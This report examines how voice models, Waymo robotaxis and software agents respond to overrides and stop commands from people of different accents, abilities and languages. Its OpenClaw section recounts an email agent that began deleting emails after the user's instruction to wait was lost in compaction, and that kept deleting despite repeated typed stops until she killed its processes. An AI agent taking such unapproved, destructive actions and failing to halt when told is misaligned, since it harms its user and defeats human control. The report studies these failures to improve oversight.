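Speech-to-speech models don't need a transcript, but they can still interpret some voices less accurately than others. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi published an audit of OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. The audit used 120 sentences, each with a comprehension question, in 24 synthetic voices that varied by accent, age and gender. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

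| Accent of the synthetic voice | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

With the drop of about five points, both models made 1.9 times as many errors with Mandarin-accented voices as with General American ones. In twenty requests to gpt-realtime-2, a speaker with the General American voice could expect about 1.2 errors, and a speaker with the Mandarin accent about 2.4.

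The same Google speech synthesiser produced every voice, which lets the audit compare identical sentences. However, a flaw in the synthesiser's imitation of a Mandarin accent could account for part of the gap. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap can't come only from a match between Google's synthesiser and Google's model, because OpenAI's model also showed a gap. Their argument is fair, but a badly imitated accent could confuse both models. They checked their method against real conversations only for open speech models, not for these two commercial systems.

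They also showed that developers can narrow such gaps without making anyone worse off. They attached a small trained component to an open speech model to separate information about the speaker's voice from information about the words. On recordings of real accented speakers, the word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the group with the most errors and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the group with the fewest.

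A speech model can transcribe an accent accurately and still give its speakers less helpful answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to three speech models in cloned voices with six accents. Two of the models transcribed Eastern European voices more accurately than any others. But when 18 people compared the three models' written answers, without knowing which accent had prompted them, they rated the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices as less helpful than those to American voices. They rated the answers to Indian voices the most helpful.

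The reason isn't clear. The third model, which contributed to the combined rating, transcribed Eastern European voices badly, so misheard words may explain part of the difference. Each accent also had only two cloned voices, one male and one female, so some of the effect could come from those particular voices. Still, a developer who checks only transcripts could miss cases in which a speaker's question is recognised correctly but gets a vaguer answer.

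### A robot tested on unfamiliar accents

The consequences are more physical when a speech model controls a robot. In *Late Breaking Results*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Speech-π0.5, a model that turns spoken instructions directly into movements. They taught an existing robot-control model to handle speech by adding two adapters (small sets of trainable weights), one for audio and one for the task. For comparison, they also trained a version with a single adapter for both.

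They tested the two versions on simulated tasks, first with the synthetic voices used in training and then with ten synthetic voices whose accents were new to the model. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks and voices | Separate adapters | Single adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, training voices | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Spatial tasks, new accents | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Object tasks, training voices | 86.0% | 69.0% |
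| Object tasks, new accents | 84.8% | 38.0% |

The version with separate adapters lost only a few points with new accents. The single-adapter version also handled the spatial tasks but failed most of the object tasks. If its developers had tested only the spatial tasks, they could have concluded that accents made almost no difference.

The new voices differed in both accent and speech synthesiser, so the test can't separate the two effects. The test also used complete instructions rather than corrections to a moving robot. For corrections, speed would matter as well as accuracy. Speech-π0.5 started moving after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for a system that transcribed the instruction first. But the slower system completed about 95% of the tasks, and Nan and colleagues don't report how it did with new accents.

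### Repeating, changing accent or giving up

Repeating a correction gives the agent time to act on the mistake. In the Spanish calls, the agents took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to reply. If a correction takes two seconds to say, a speaker whom the agent mishears loses about five seconds before finding out, which is easily enough time for an agent to register a deal.

Being misunderstood by a voice agent can also be humiliating. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) asked 43 native English speakers to rate AI responses to questions in various accents. Some responses asked speakers who were already using English to repeat the question in English. One participant called this "very rude". Another had understood the speaker easily and thought the failure could be dangerous if it kept people from reporting problems. The researchers selected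 the responses by hand, so the comments show how people react to such requests but not how often speakers face them.

Speakers can also try to change their accent. This may help if they know which sounds the system gets wrong, but the agent's reply seldom shows which ones. Putting on another accent also takes attention, and may be hardest when people are alarmed and need to stop something quickly. The extra effort may even make recognition worse, as it did for callers to the train timetable service who over-articulated their corrections.

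Spelling out a word is another common tactic. Ray and colleagues found that agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when simulated customers spelled them letter by letter. The agents then couldn't confirm who the customer was, which blocked the rest of the task.

Speakers can reasonably give up on voice if the agent also accepts typing or can transfer the call to a person. Otherwise, they lose the service or accept the agent's mistake. Some people don't get the chance to try again, such as job applicants who never see the transcript of their recorded interview and so can't correct it. Koenecke told Axios (*AI can't hear everyone equally*) that many large companies use HireVue, an interview tool that automatically transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers.

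Popoca Moran and colleagues suggest that phone agents read each amount back and ask for confirmation. The caller can then catch an error before the agent acts on it, but the same recogniser still has to transcribe a spoken "no" correctly. Pressing a key to accept or reject the amount would work equally well for callers with any accent, if they can reach the keypad.

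## Directing a driverless car from the street or the passenger seat

A passenger in an ordinary taxi can ask the driver to stop, and a police officer can direct the driver by hand signal. In a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, the software has to recognize the officer's signal, and the passenger has to find a button or reach somebody who can help. Most of the evidence on how well this works concerns Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company.

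### Who can direct a robotaxi, and how

Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews may need to stop a robotaxi or send it another way. Passengers may need to get out early. Waymo's remote staff can also step in, usually after the car sends a request or a person asks for help. The table draws on Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars, and on the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with a California regulator.

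| Who | Channel | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Officer on the street | Hand signals | The car recognises the officer and the gesture |
| Officer in a vehicle behind | Flashing lights | The car detects the lights and finds a safe place to stop |
| Officer beside a stopped car | Opening a door | Waymo unlocks the door, or the officer breaks a window |
| Officer who wants to drive the car | Hotline, QR code on the window or steering-wheel button | Waymo's staff authorise manual driving |
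| Passenger | "Pull over" button on the in-car screen or in the app | The car finds a safe place to stop |
| Passenger | Voice call or chat with support staff | Somebody answers, typically within 60 seconds |
| Remote staff | Advice to the car or, rarely, moving it remotely | The car asks for help, or somebody raises the alarm |

An officer has to contact Waymo before driving one of its driverless cars. The gear selector, parking brake and power button don't respond while the car is in autonomous mode, and the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only start a call. This keeps strangers from taking over the car, but it also keeps an officer from moving it out of an ambulance's way without calling first. Opening a door isn't a way to stop a moving car, though it does keep a stopped one from driving off.

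Remote staff have limited control over a driverless car. They normally give it information or suggestions while it continues to drive itself. In rare cases they can move it directly, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder, but only very slowly and over a very short distance. If support staff learn that a rider may be committing a crime, they can also end the trip, which makes the car pull over. But a car that has misunderstood a situation may not ask for help, so staff may not know that anything is wrong.

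Calling the company takes time as well. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds and about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. These deadlines may be short enough when officials need to close a street around a fire, but they are far too long when a car is about to hit someone.

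### Reading an officer's signals

To obey a hand signal, a car has to detect the person, recognize that they are authorized to direct traffic, interpret the gesture and decide whether it applies to this car or one in the next lane. Waymo's guide describes sensors that identify responders by their appearance and emergency vehicles by features such as sirens and flashing lights. The company designed the car to respond to "customary" instructions from responders. The guide doesn't list these instructions or report what share of them the car obeys.

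Personalisation helped some users of voice and facial controls, but it isn't practical for hand signals because a robotaxi has to interpret an unfamiliar officer's signals correctly on the first attempt. It also can't stop for everyone who raises a hand, because pranksters could then stop it at will. A stricter test of who counts as an officer would reduce these false stops but could make the car miss more genuine signals, especially from officers who look or move differently from those in its training data.

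In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with responders. The review included tests on a closed course, where the car had to recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. Waymo announced that the programme was consistent with an industry best-practice guideline, AVSC-I-01-2024.

These tests showed that the car could follow an officer's signals in at least some conditions. But the announcement doesn't give the number of officers, gestures or trials, so readers can't tell from the tests how often the car would miss a signal on a busy street. It also doesn't include a description of the officers, which would help readers judge whether the car obeys some of them less reliably than others.

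### What police officers report

The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American policing organisation, spoke to police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. One problem they shared, according to PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), was driverless cars failing to respond properly to officers directing traffic. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in San Francisco, said the cars had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". One Waymo stopped for a motorcycle officer at an intersection, then drove around the officer into a lane meant for a motorcade.

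William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, had seen similar behaviour from Cruise, which used to operate there. Its cars kept approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety. White said Waymo's response to traffic control was inconsistent too, "especially with mounted officers".

White's remark is the only hint in PERF's interviews that a car may respond less reliably to some officers than to others. Mounted officers have a different outline from officers on foot and signal from higher up, which could make their gestures harder to recognise. But White gave no figures, and mounted officers may work more often at crowded events, where the cars have trouble anyway.

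The interviews don't cover whether recognition varies with an officer's height, skin colour or way of moving, but there are reasons to check. In DREDF's *Disability Advocacy Organizations Submit Letter Calling for Disability-Inclusive AV Policy* (2026), a coalition of disability organisations told the US Senate that research and recent anecdotes suggest some companies aren't training their cars to detect wheelchair users or people with darker skin. That concern is about pedestrians, but a car that fails to detect a person can't obey their signals either. The doubts about gesture recognition for people with tremors or missing limbs also apply here, for instance to a road worker with an injured arm.

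Officers also differ in how well they know the controls. Companies offer training, and Waymo has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, but White said Austin's police were so short-staffed that officers found it hard to attend. The procedures are also easy to get wrong. PERF lists making sure the car is in Park as one way to disable it, but doesn't mention that an officer can't shift it into Park until Waymo has turned off autonomous mode. Jones expected the problem to grow as more companies arrive, since no officer will remember 50 different sets of instructions.

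Because hand signals don't reliably direct robotaxis, police try to keep the cars away from places where officers are directing traffic. They ask companies to geofence these areas, or mark them as off limits on the cars' maps. Austin recommends a distance of 1,000 feet, and its dispatch system automatically emails the companies about serious fires. Automatic emails work less well for police calls, since one shooting may close a whole block and another may not. In Phoenix, officers found it time-consuming to phone the company about every road closure.

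California's new rules give such requests more force. According to Sierra Daily News, cars already inside a restricted zone must leave, and a company whose cars violate the restriction can lose its permit. Digital orders also make control more equal, because they work the same way whatever the official looks like. But they don't help an officer who comes across an accident and has to stop the next car by hand.

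Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many hand signals their cars miss. White said Waymo had reviewed its own video of one incident and concluded that the car had operated within its parameters. Footage from an officer's body camera then showed the car breaking the law.

The officials did not think robotaxis endangered the public more than human drivers, and Jones said they were doing "a pretty good job" overall. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be harder for police to direct.

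### The freeway incidents of 2026

In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade described a failed attempt to stop his robotaxi on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May. The car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through a line of cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone repeatedly shouting "Stop Waymo". The robotaxi eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential area.

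Waymo's documents don't list shouting as a way to direct its cars, so the shouting itself probably had no effect. Flashing lights should have made the car look for a safe place to stop, which may be why it took the exit, but ABC7 doesn't say whether the patrol car had its lights on. It also doesn't say whether Slade or his partner, who feared for their lives, pressed "Pull over".

Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and stopped freeway rides, which it resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were holding back traffic with their cars while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap between the patrol cars. Several officers moved their cars to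 block it, and after one swerved into the gap, the Waymo stayed in line.

The officers stopped the car only by getting in its way. They had no contact with Waymo's remote staff before or after the incident. Blocking the road with a patrol car works regardless of an officer's voice, size or gestures, but blocking it on a motorcycle is dangerous, and an officer on foot can hardly do it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. The DMV said in a statement that the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that this had continued despite earlier corrective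 actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while rides on city streets continued.

The ban is therefore mainly a response to poor driving rather than to failed overrides. Cones and signs should have kept the cars out of the construction zones without anyone having to stop them. The incident on Interstate 280 is closer to a failed override, because the police were already directing traffic and the car tried to get past them. Neither problem appears to have depended on who the officers were. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways, but hand signals are not listed.

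The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* mentions Waymo cars that drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles and blocked ambulances on their way to a shooting in Austin. Any responder could have faced these problems, though the consequences may have been worst for waiting patients.

### What the "Pull over" button does

Waymo's passengers can end a ride early by pressing "Pull over" on the in-car screen or in the app. The car confirms the request with a sound and a message, then looks for a suitable place to stop, taking into account parking laws, other road users, possible congestion and the passenger's convenience. Waymo's plan doesn't give a typical or maximum time for pulling over.

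The button is therefore a request to stop soon rather than an emergency brake. This is usually sensible, since a sudden halt in a freeway lane could kill the passenger. But even someone who can reach the button instantly may have to wait for the car to stop. That delay is the same for everyone, but passengers differ in how long they first take to notice a problem and find the button.

Passengers can also contact support staff, who typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. A car going 30 miles per hour covers about 800 metres in that time. Under the plan, passengers are told not to touch the steering wheel or other driving controls, so they have no manual override like the trim wheel in a cockpit.

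### How the options differ between passengers

The table compares several groups' options under Waymo's plan. The difficulties in the last column are inferences from the plan's description of the controls, because the plan includes no tests of how well each group can stop a ride.

| Passenger | Ways to end the ride | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | App with a screen reader, or a call to support | Finding buttons on the in-car touchscreen |
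| Deaf | Either button, or text chat with support | The in-car support line is a voice call |
| Limited use of the hands | Either button, if within reach | No spoken stop command |
| Reads only Spanish or Chinese | Either button, in that language | In-car text follows the language of the phone that ordered the ride |
| Reads only French, German, Italian or Polish | App in that language | In-car screen isn't available in that language |
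| Reads only another language | Either button, without a translation | Both the app and the in-car screen are in a foreign language |

Waymo regularly tests its app with the screen readers built into Android phones and iPhones, which read the screen aloud, so blind passengers can use it. The plan's accessibility section doesn't describe a screen reader for the in-car screen. A blind passenger whose friend ordered the ride, or whose own phone battery runs out, may therefore have to find an unfamiliar button on a smooth touchscreen.

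A deaf passenger can see the confirmation that the car is pulling over and can type to support staff. But when staff contact the passenger first, they speak through the car's loudspeakers. The plan mentions on-screen instructions for interrupted trips but doesn't explain how staff would reach a deaf passenger who isn't looking at the screen.

Every method in the plan, including calling support, starts with pressing something, which may be hard for riders with limited use of their hands. They might be able to press the button in the app using voice commands or an external switch connected to their phone, but the plan mentions only tests with screen readers. People who can't leave their wheelchair don't ride in Waymo's driverless cars. The company sends them an accessible van with a human driver, so they can ask the driver to stop but can't choose to ride alone.

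Language matters less for pressing a single button than for correcting a voice agent, because a passenger can learn what the button does before the ride. It matters more once something unexpected happens and the passenger has to explain it to support staff. The plan's section on support doesn't list the languages staff speak. A companion can have trouble even if the car supports their language. If a woman orders the ride on an English-language phone, her Spanish-speaking father will see English on the screen.

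Passengers have to notice that something is wrong before any of these controls can help. Slade saw the cones, lights and signs. A blind passenger might have noticed only the acceleration and the shouting, and a deaf passenger might have seen the cones but missed the shouts. Waymo has a setting that adds more spoken information during the ride, such as why the car is yielding. This is useful in normal traffic, but the explanations presumably depend on what the car has detected, so it can't warn a passenger about a lane closure that its software hasn't recognised.

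### What blind passengers report

Human drivers sometimes refuse to carry guide dogs, although US law forbids it. For many blind people, this is a more common problem than a robotaxi that won't stop. Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert in the San Francisco area, recalled a driver who let her and a friend get in, then pulled over moments later and forced them out because of her dog. In Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb*, Greco said that driverless cars remove this problem because there is no driver to refuse the ride.

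In a New York Times article that The Star republished, other blind passengers said they value being alone. Ruben Brunt, who sometimes travels for an hour just to ride in a Waymo, described feeling independent and "actually having the control". Claire Stanley, who is legally blind, is wary of riding with a driver she can't see. These passengers gain real control over their own lives, but their accounts don't establish that a passenger could stop the car in an emergency. A human driver can respond to a spoken "stop", but can also override the passenger.

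Waymo has given money to some of the disability organisations it works with and has featured blind riders in its publicity, so endorsements from those organisations should be treated with caution. That isn't a reason to dismiss the experiences of individual riders, who often compare companies in detail. Kevin Chao, a blind early user of several services, called Waymo "by far the best" in Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*. The app gave the distance and direction to the car, which could play a melody to help Chao find it.

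Chao and Greco had much more trouble with Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has no steering wheel. Its touchscreens did not work with Chao's screen reader. "I had to get a sighted person to control everything," Chao said. Greco heard no spoken instructions after getting in and had no obvious way to find the button that starts the ride.

The only Braille Greco found was on the emergency call button overhead. When she tried to read it, her light touch set off a call, and the staff asked her not to press it again except in an emergency. Sighted passengers can read the label without risking a false alarm. A blind passenger who has set one off may well hesitate to touch the button again. Putting the Braille beside the button or requiring a firmer press would probably prevent accidental calls, although a firmer press could make the button harder to use for people with weak hands.

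Both accounts concern a service in its early stages, and Evinced has an interest in finding faults because it sells accessibility software. Still, the problems are specific enough for Zoox to check. The accounts are good evidence about who can find and use the controls, but neither Chao nor Greco describes trying to stop a Zoox or a Waymo mid-ride, so they don't show how long a blind passenger would take to do it.

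Stopping the car isn't always enough, either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Erik Knaresboro, a campaigner quoted by Evinced, worried about how disabled passengers would cope with such stops. A blind passenger might not know where the traffic was moving or whether it was safe to get out. Waymo's cars do give both audible and visual warnings if a cyclist or other road user approaches as the door opens.

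### What regulators require and measure

California requires robotaxi companies to make their passenger safety measures accessible to everyone, including people with limited mobility or impaired vision. The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's plan in August 2026. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) says staff checked whether the plan was complete and met the commission's requirements, and had asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about major disruptions. The approval doesn't cite any test of whether disabled passengers can stop a ride.

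Three organisations for blind people were among the 29 supporters of the application, and neither of the two objections concerned accessibility. That suggests these organisations see the service as a clear improvement on what blind people had before. The support and objections can't show whether deaf passengers, people with limited use of their hands or those who speak other languages can stop the car equally well.

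The United States has no federal accessibility standards for driverless passenger cars. In the letter published by DREDF, the disability organisations asked Congress to require such standards. They also wanted companies' safety assessments to cover whether people with sensory and cognitive disabilities can use the controls. Cognitive disabilities deserve more attention than they get in Waymo's plan, since a frightened passenger may be able to see and press every button but not know which one to use.

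There appear to be no public figures on how often "Pull over" requests succeed or how long they take for any group of passengers. Waymo could probably produce some from its records, for example by comparing requests from the app with those from the in-car screen, or requests made in different languages. Comparing disabled passengers with others would require volunteers, because the company doesn't necessarily know who is disabled and shouldn't collect that information without permission. For hand signals, a closed-course test like TÜV SÜD's could use officers of different builds and skin colours, on foot, on horseback and on motorcycles, and count how many of each officer's signals the car missed.

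## Stopping a software agent from a phone or with a screen reader

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as sorting email or shopping online. Stopping one takes no physical strength and usually no speech, because most agents accept typed messages. But the user has to find out in time what the agent is doing and know which words or buttons will stop it.

### How an agent kept deleting emails

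OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can manage an inbox, run programs and browse the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let it work on her email. Most of what is known about this comes from her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot.

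Yue told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction to wait was lost in this step, and the agent carried on without it.

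The agent then began running commands to delete old emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. One included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and, as she later told it, "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026)).

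It isn't clear how many emails Yue lost. IBTimes UK reported thousands, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single news report and says only that the agent tried to delete emails. At least one command was meant to move emails to the trash, where they are often recoverable for a while, but none of these accounts mentions whether she got them back.

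### Messages to the model and stops enforced by software

In an agent like OpenClaw, a language model decides what to do next, and ordinary software passes messages to the model and runs its commands. A typed request such as "please leave my inbox alone" works only if the software delivers it and the model then acts on it. With an enforced stop, the software recognises the command and cancels the work itself, without relying on the model.

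Yue's messages may not have reached the model in time. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January, explains that by default, when messages arrived while the agent was working, the software held them until the agent finished, then combined them and passed them on. If Yue kept this default, the model couldn't have obeyed her during the deletions, however well it followed instructions.

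OpenClaw now delivers such messages sooner. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the model normally receives them at its next decision point, after any running command has finished, so a single command that deletes 500 emails would usually delete them all first. If the model has lined up several commands to run one after another, the software skips those that haven't started, but commands launched together all run to the end. The documentation also warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

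The table compares the main ways to stop OpenClaw.

| Method | What has to work | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | The model reads it and decides to stop | A phone |
| "/stop" or a listed phrase | The software matches the text and cancels the work | The exact wording and an authorised account |
| Stop button in the web interface | The software cancels the work | A browser connected to the agent |
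| Killing the processes | The operating system ends the program | Access to the host computer and some technical skill |

Enforced stops can fail too. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reported that, until a fix in June 2026, "/stop" did nothing while a long conversation was being compacted at the user's request. Programs that the agent has started in the background need a separate command, and OpenClaw's help page tells users to ask the agent to run it, so stopping them still depends on the model.

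Yue's original instruction, like her later messages, was only text for the model to follow. If the software itself had blocked every delete command until she approved it, compaction could not have removed the safeguard.

### Which phrases count as a stop

OpenClaw already had an enforced stop that worked from a phone. Users could send "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software removed any spaces around the message, converted it to lower case and checked whether the result was identical to a word on the list. "STOP OPENCLAW" wasn't, so the software treated it as ordinary conversation. A bare "stop" would probably have worked, though there is no report of anyone trying it on Yue's set-up.

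Within days of the incident, the developers added phrases to the list. OpenClaw (2026) didn't mention Yue in its notes for version 2026.2.24, but the new phrases include all three of her commands, and one of the examples in the notes is "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The software also began to ignore punctuation at the end of a message. The table shows how the rules apply to Yue's commands and three other messages.

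| Message | Stops the agent under the old rules | Stops the agent under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Yes | Yes |
| "Stop!" | No | Yes |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |
| "Stop deleting my emails" | No | No |

The whole message still has to match a stop command. This prevents an ordinary instruction such as "stop reminding me about the dentist" from halting the agent. But a frightened user might type "stop deleting my emails", which wouldn't halt it either. As with a robotic arm, it would be safer for the agent to halt whenever a message contains "stop" and then ask whether to continue, at least while it is deleting files or sending money.

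The new version also added stop words in Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, German, Portuguese and Russian. Korean, Bengali and Turkish are not in the release notes. The word "stop" in an unlisted language reaches the model as an ordinary message, which it may follow less reliably than the same message in English.

Even speakers of the listed languages have less guidance than English speakers. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases but says only that "common" triggers work in other languages. The code that added the English phrases removed punctuation only from the end of a message, but Spanish exclamations also begin with an inverted exclamation mark. A correctly punctuated Spanish command could therefore fail unless the developers changed this rule when they added Spanish.

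When people dictate their messages because they can't easily type, the software might well write "stop open claw" as three words, which doesn't match "stop openclaw". Saying only "stop" is safer, provided the software recognises the speaker's voice.

### Who could have stopped Yue's agent

Yue's messages would have failed for anyone using the same version and settings of OpenClaw, so the incident isn't evidence that the software responds to some people's commands less than others'.

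Access to the override that finally worked is much less equal. Yue was close enough to run to the computer and knew how to kill the right processes. Someone who was at work, or who couldn't move quickly, would have taken longer to reach it. According to IBTimes UK, several commenters on her post worried that less technical users could do little to intervene. Such users could still have unplugged the computer, which takes no expertise, but only if the agent ran on one they could reach.

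A helper may not be able to step in either. According to AllThings.How, OpenClaw drops commands from senders who aren't on its list of approved users. This keeps strangers from interfering, but "/stop" could also do nothing when a relative texts it from their own phone. Owners who might need help could add a trusted person to the list in advance.

Knowing the right phrase is also a skill. Yue works on AI safety and had used the agent for weeks, but in an emergency she typed what came naturally. A large stop button in the chat would have helped her more than a longer list of phrases, because she wouldn't have had to remember any wording.

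### Following an agent with a screen reader

Blind people can send a chat message as easily as anyone else if the app works with their screen reader, but they may have more trouble noticing that an agent needs stopping. A screen reader presents a page one item at a time, in speech or on a braille display, and the user moves through it with the keyboard, often using shortcuts to jump between headings or links. A sighted person can glance at a page of search results and notice that the agent clicked the wrong one, while a blind person may not reach the other results until the agent has moved on.

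Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, give the example of a user asking an agent to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart. Several flavours had the same lowest price, but the agent picked one without mentioning the others. It had followed the instruction, so the user had no reason to object and no way of knowing there was a choice.

To find out how often this happens, Peng and colleagues had four blind or low-vision people use an agent for everyday web tasks for a week. The agent was based on TaxyAI, an open-source program that operates a web browser. It reported completing 484 tasks but did only 189 correctly. It made a mistake in 113. In the other 182, it should have asked the user a question because the request left out details, such as travel dates, or because several options fitted the request.

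These tasks took the agent 4.5 steps on average, and it needed the user's input at about the third step. A user still listening to a description of the page could easily miss that point.

In interviews afterwards, participants said that in 95% of the ambiguous situations they hadn't realised there were several valid options. That figure is hard to interpret because the interviews seem to have covered only 12 ambiguous tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 12 comes to 95%. But the participants clearly missed most of the choices.

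They still liked the agent. Tasks took 42 seconds each with it, compared with 217 seconds with a screen reader alone, and they completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it. A blind user who gives up agents because they are hard to supervise therefore loses more than a sighted user would.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae in response. Before each step, a language model (GPT-4o) writes and answers questions about the request, such as whether more than one item on the page fits it or whether any details are missing. If there is a choice to make and Morae has enough information to describe it, it stops and prompts the user to choose. If it needs more information, it looks for that first, for example by sorting the products by price. Otherwise it carries on.

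When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone and creates a short form with the available options, labelled so that users can move through it easily with a screen reader. Other sounds indicate that the agent has clicked, typed or completed an action. Users can also ask a second model to check the result.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator, then a leading commercial agent, and with a simpler version that had only an instruction to pause when the user's preferences were unclear. For tasks that required a pause, success meant stopping at exactly the right step.

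| | Simple instruction | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was required | 18.0% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Success when no pause was required | 33.1% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
| Share of required pauses made | 18.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 60.0% | 58.7% | 59.7% |

Morae detected more of the choices than Operator did but performed worse on tasks that didn't involve a choice. It still missed about 30% of the required pauses, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. These errors resemble missed stops and false stops, except that the agent decides when to hand control to the user.

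The poor results for the simple instruction suggest that a sentence like Yue's is unreliable even when the model still has it. Morae's more careful method also depends on a model's judgement. Software would be safer if it always required the user's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying or deleting files, and left the model to judge only the less serious choices.

### What blind users did with Morae

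Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI over Zoom. They were experienced screen-reader users but had never used an agent of this kind. The nine tasks included buying the highest-rated beer, changing a calendar event and inserting page numbers into a document. The table gives averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
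| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time on a task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of the agent's actions | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Awareness of the results | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. They spent most of the extra time making choices that the other agents had made for them. One participant was comfortable letting an agent proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting each person decide how often the agent should ask.

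The comparison with Operator also shows that a control can work for only some users. Operator let users take over its remote browser at any time, but it streamed the browser as images, which a screen reader couldn't read. Blind participants therefore found it difficult to check what the agent had done. The option to take over is little help to someone who can't tell when to use it, much like the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe.

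The study was small, and the people who ran it had also designed Morae. Even with Morae, participants completed only about six tasks in ten. Morae has a pause button, but the study didn't measure how quickly anyone could use it to stop a mistake. Being more aware of what the agent is doing should make it easier to stop mistakes quickly, but how much easier is unknown.

### Agents that work the way their users do

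Agents would also be easier to supervise if they used a computer the way their users do. They mostly point and click as sighted people do, so a sighted user can follow along and take over the mouse. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks, such as editing documents and changing computer settings. The sighted group relied mainly on the mouse and the other group on the keyboard. Some blind and low-vision participants moved through items in order, while others jumped around with shortcuts.

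The researchers then gave the same tasks to two AI models. In one test, the models could use only the keyboard. In another, they saw a screen magnified to 150%, as some people with low vision do, which left only about 44% of the normal screen area visible at once.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.3% | 20% |
| Keyboard only | 41.7% | 0% |
| Magnified screen | 28.3% | 0% |

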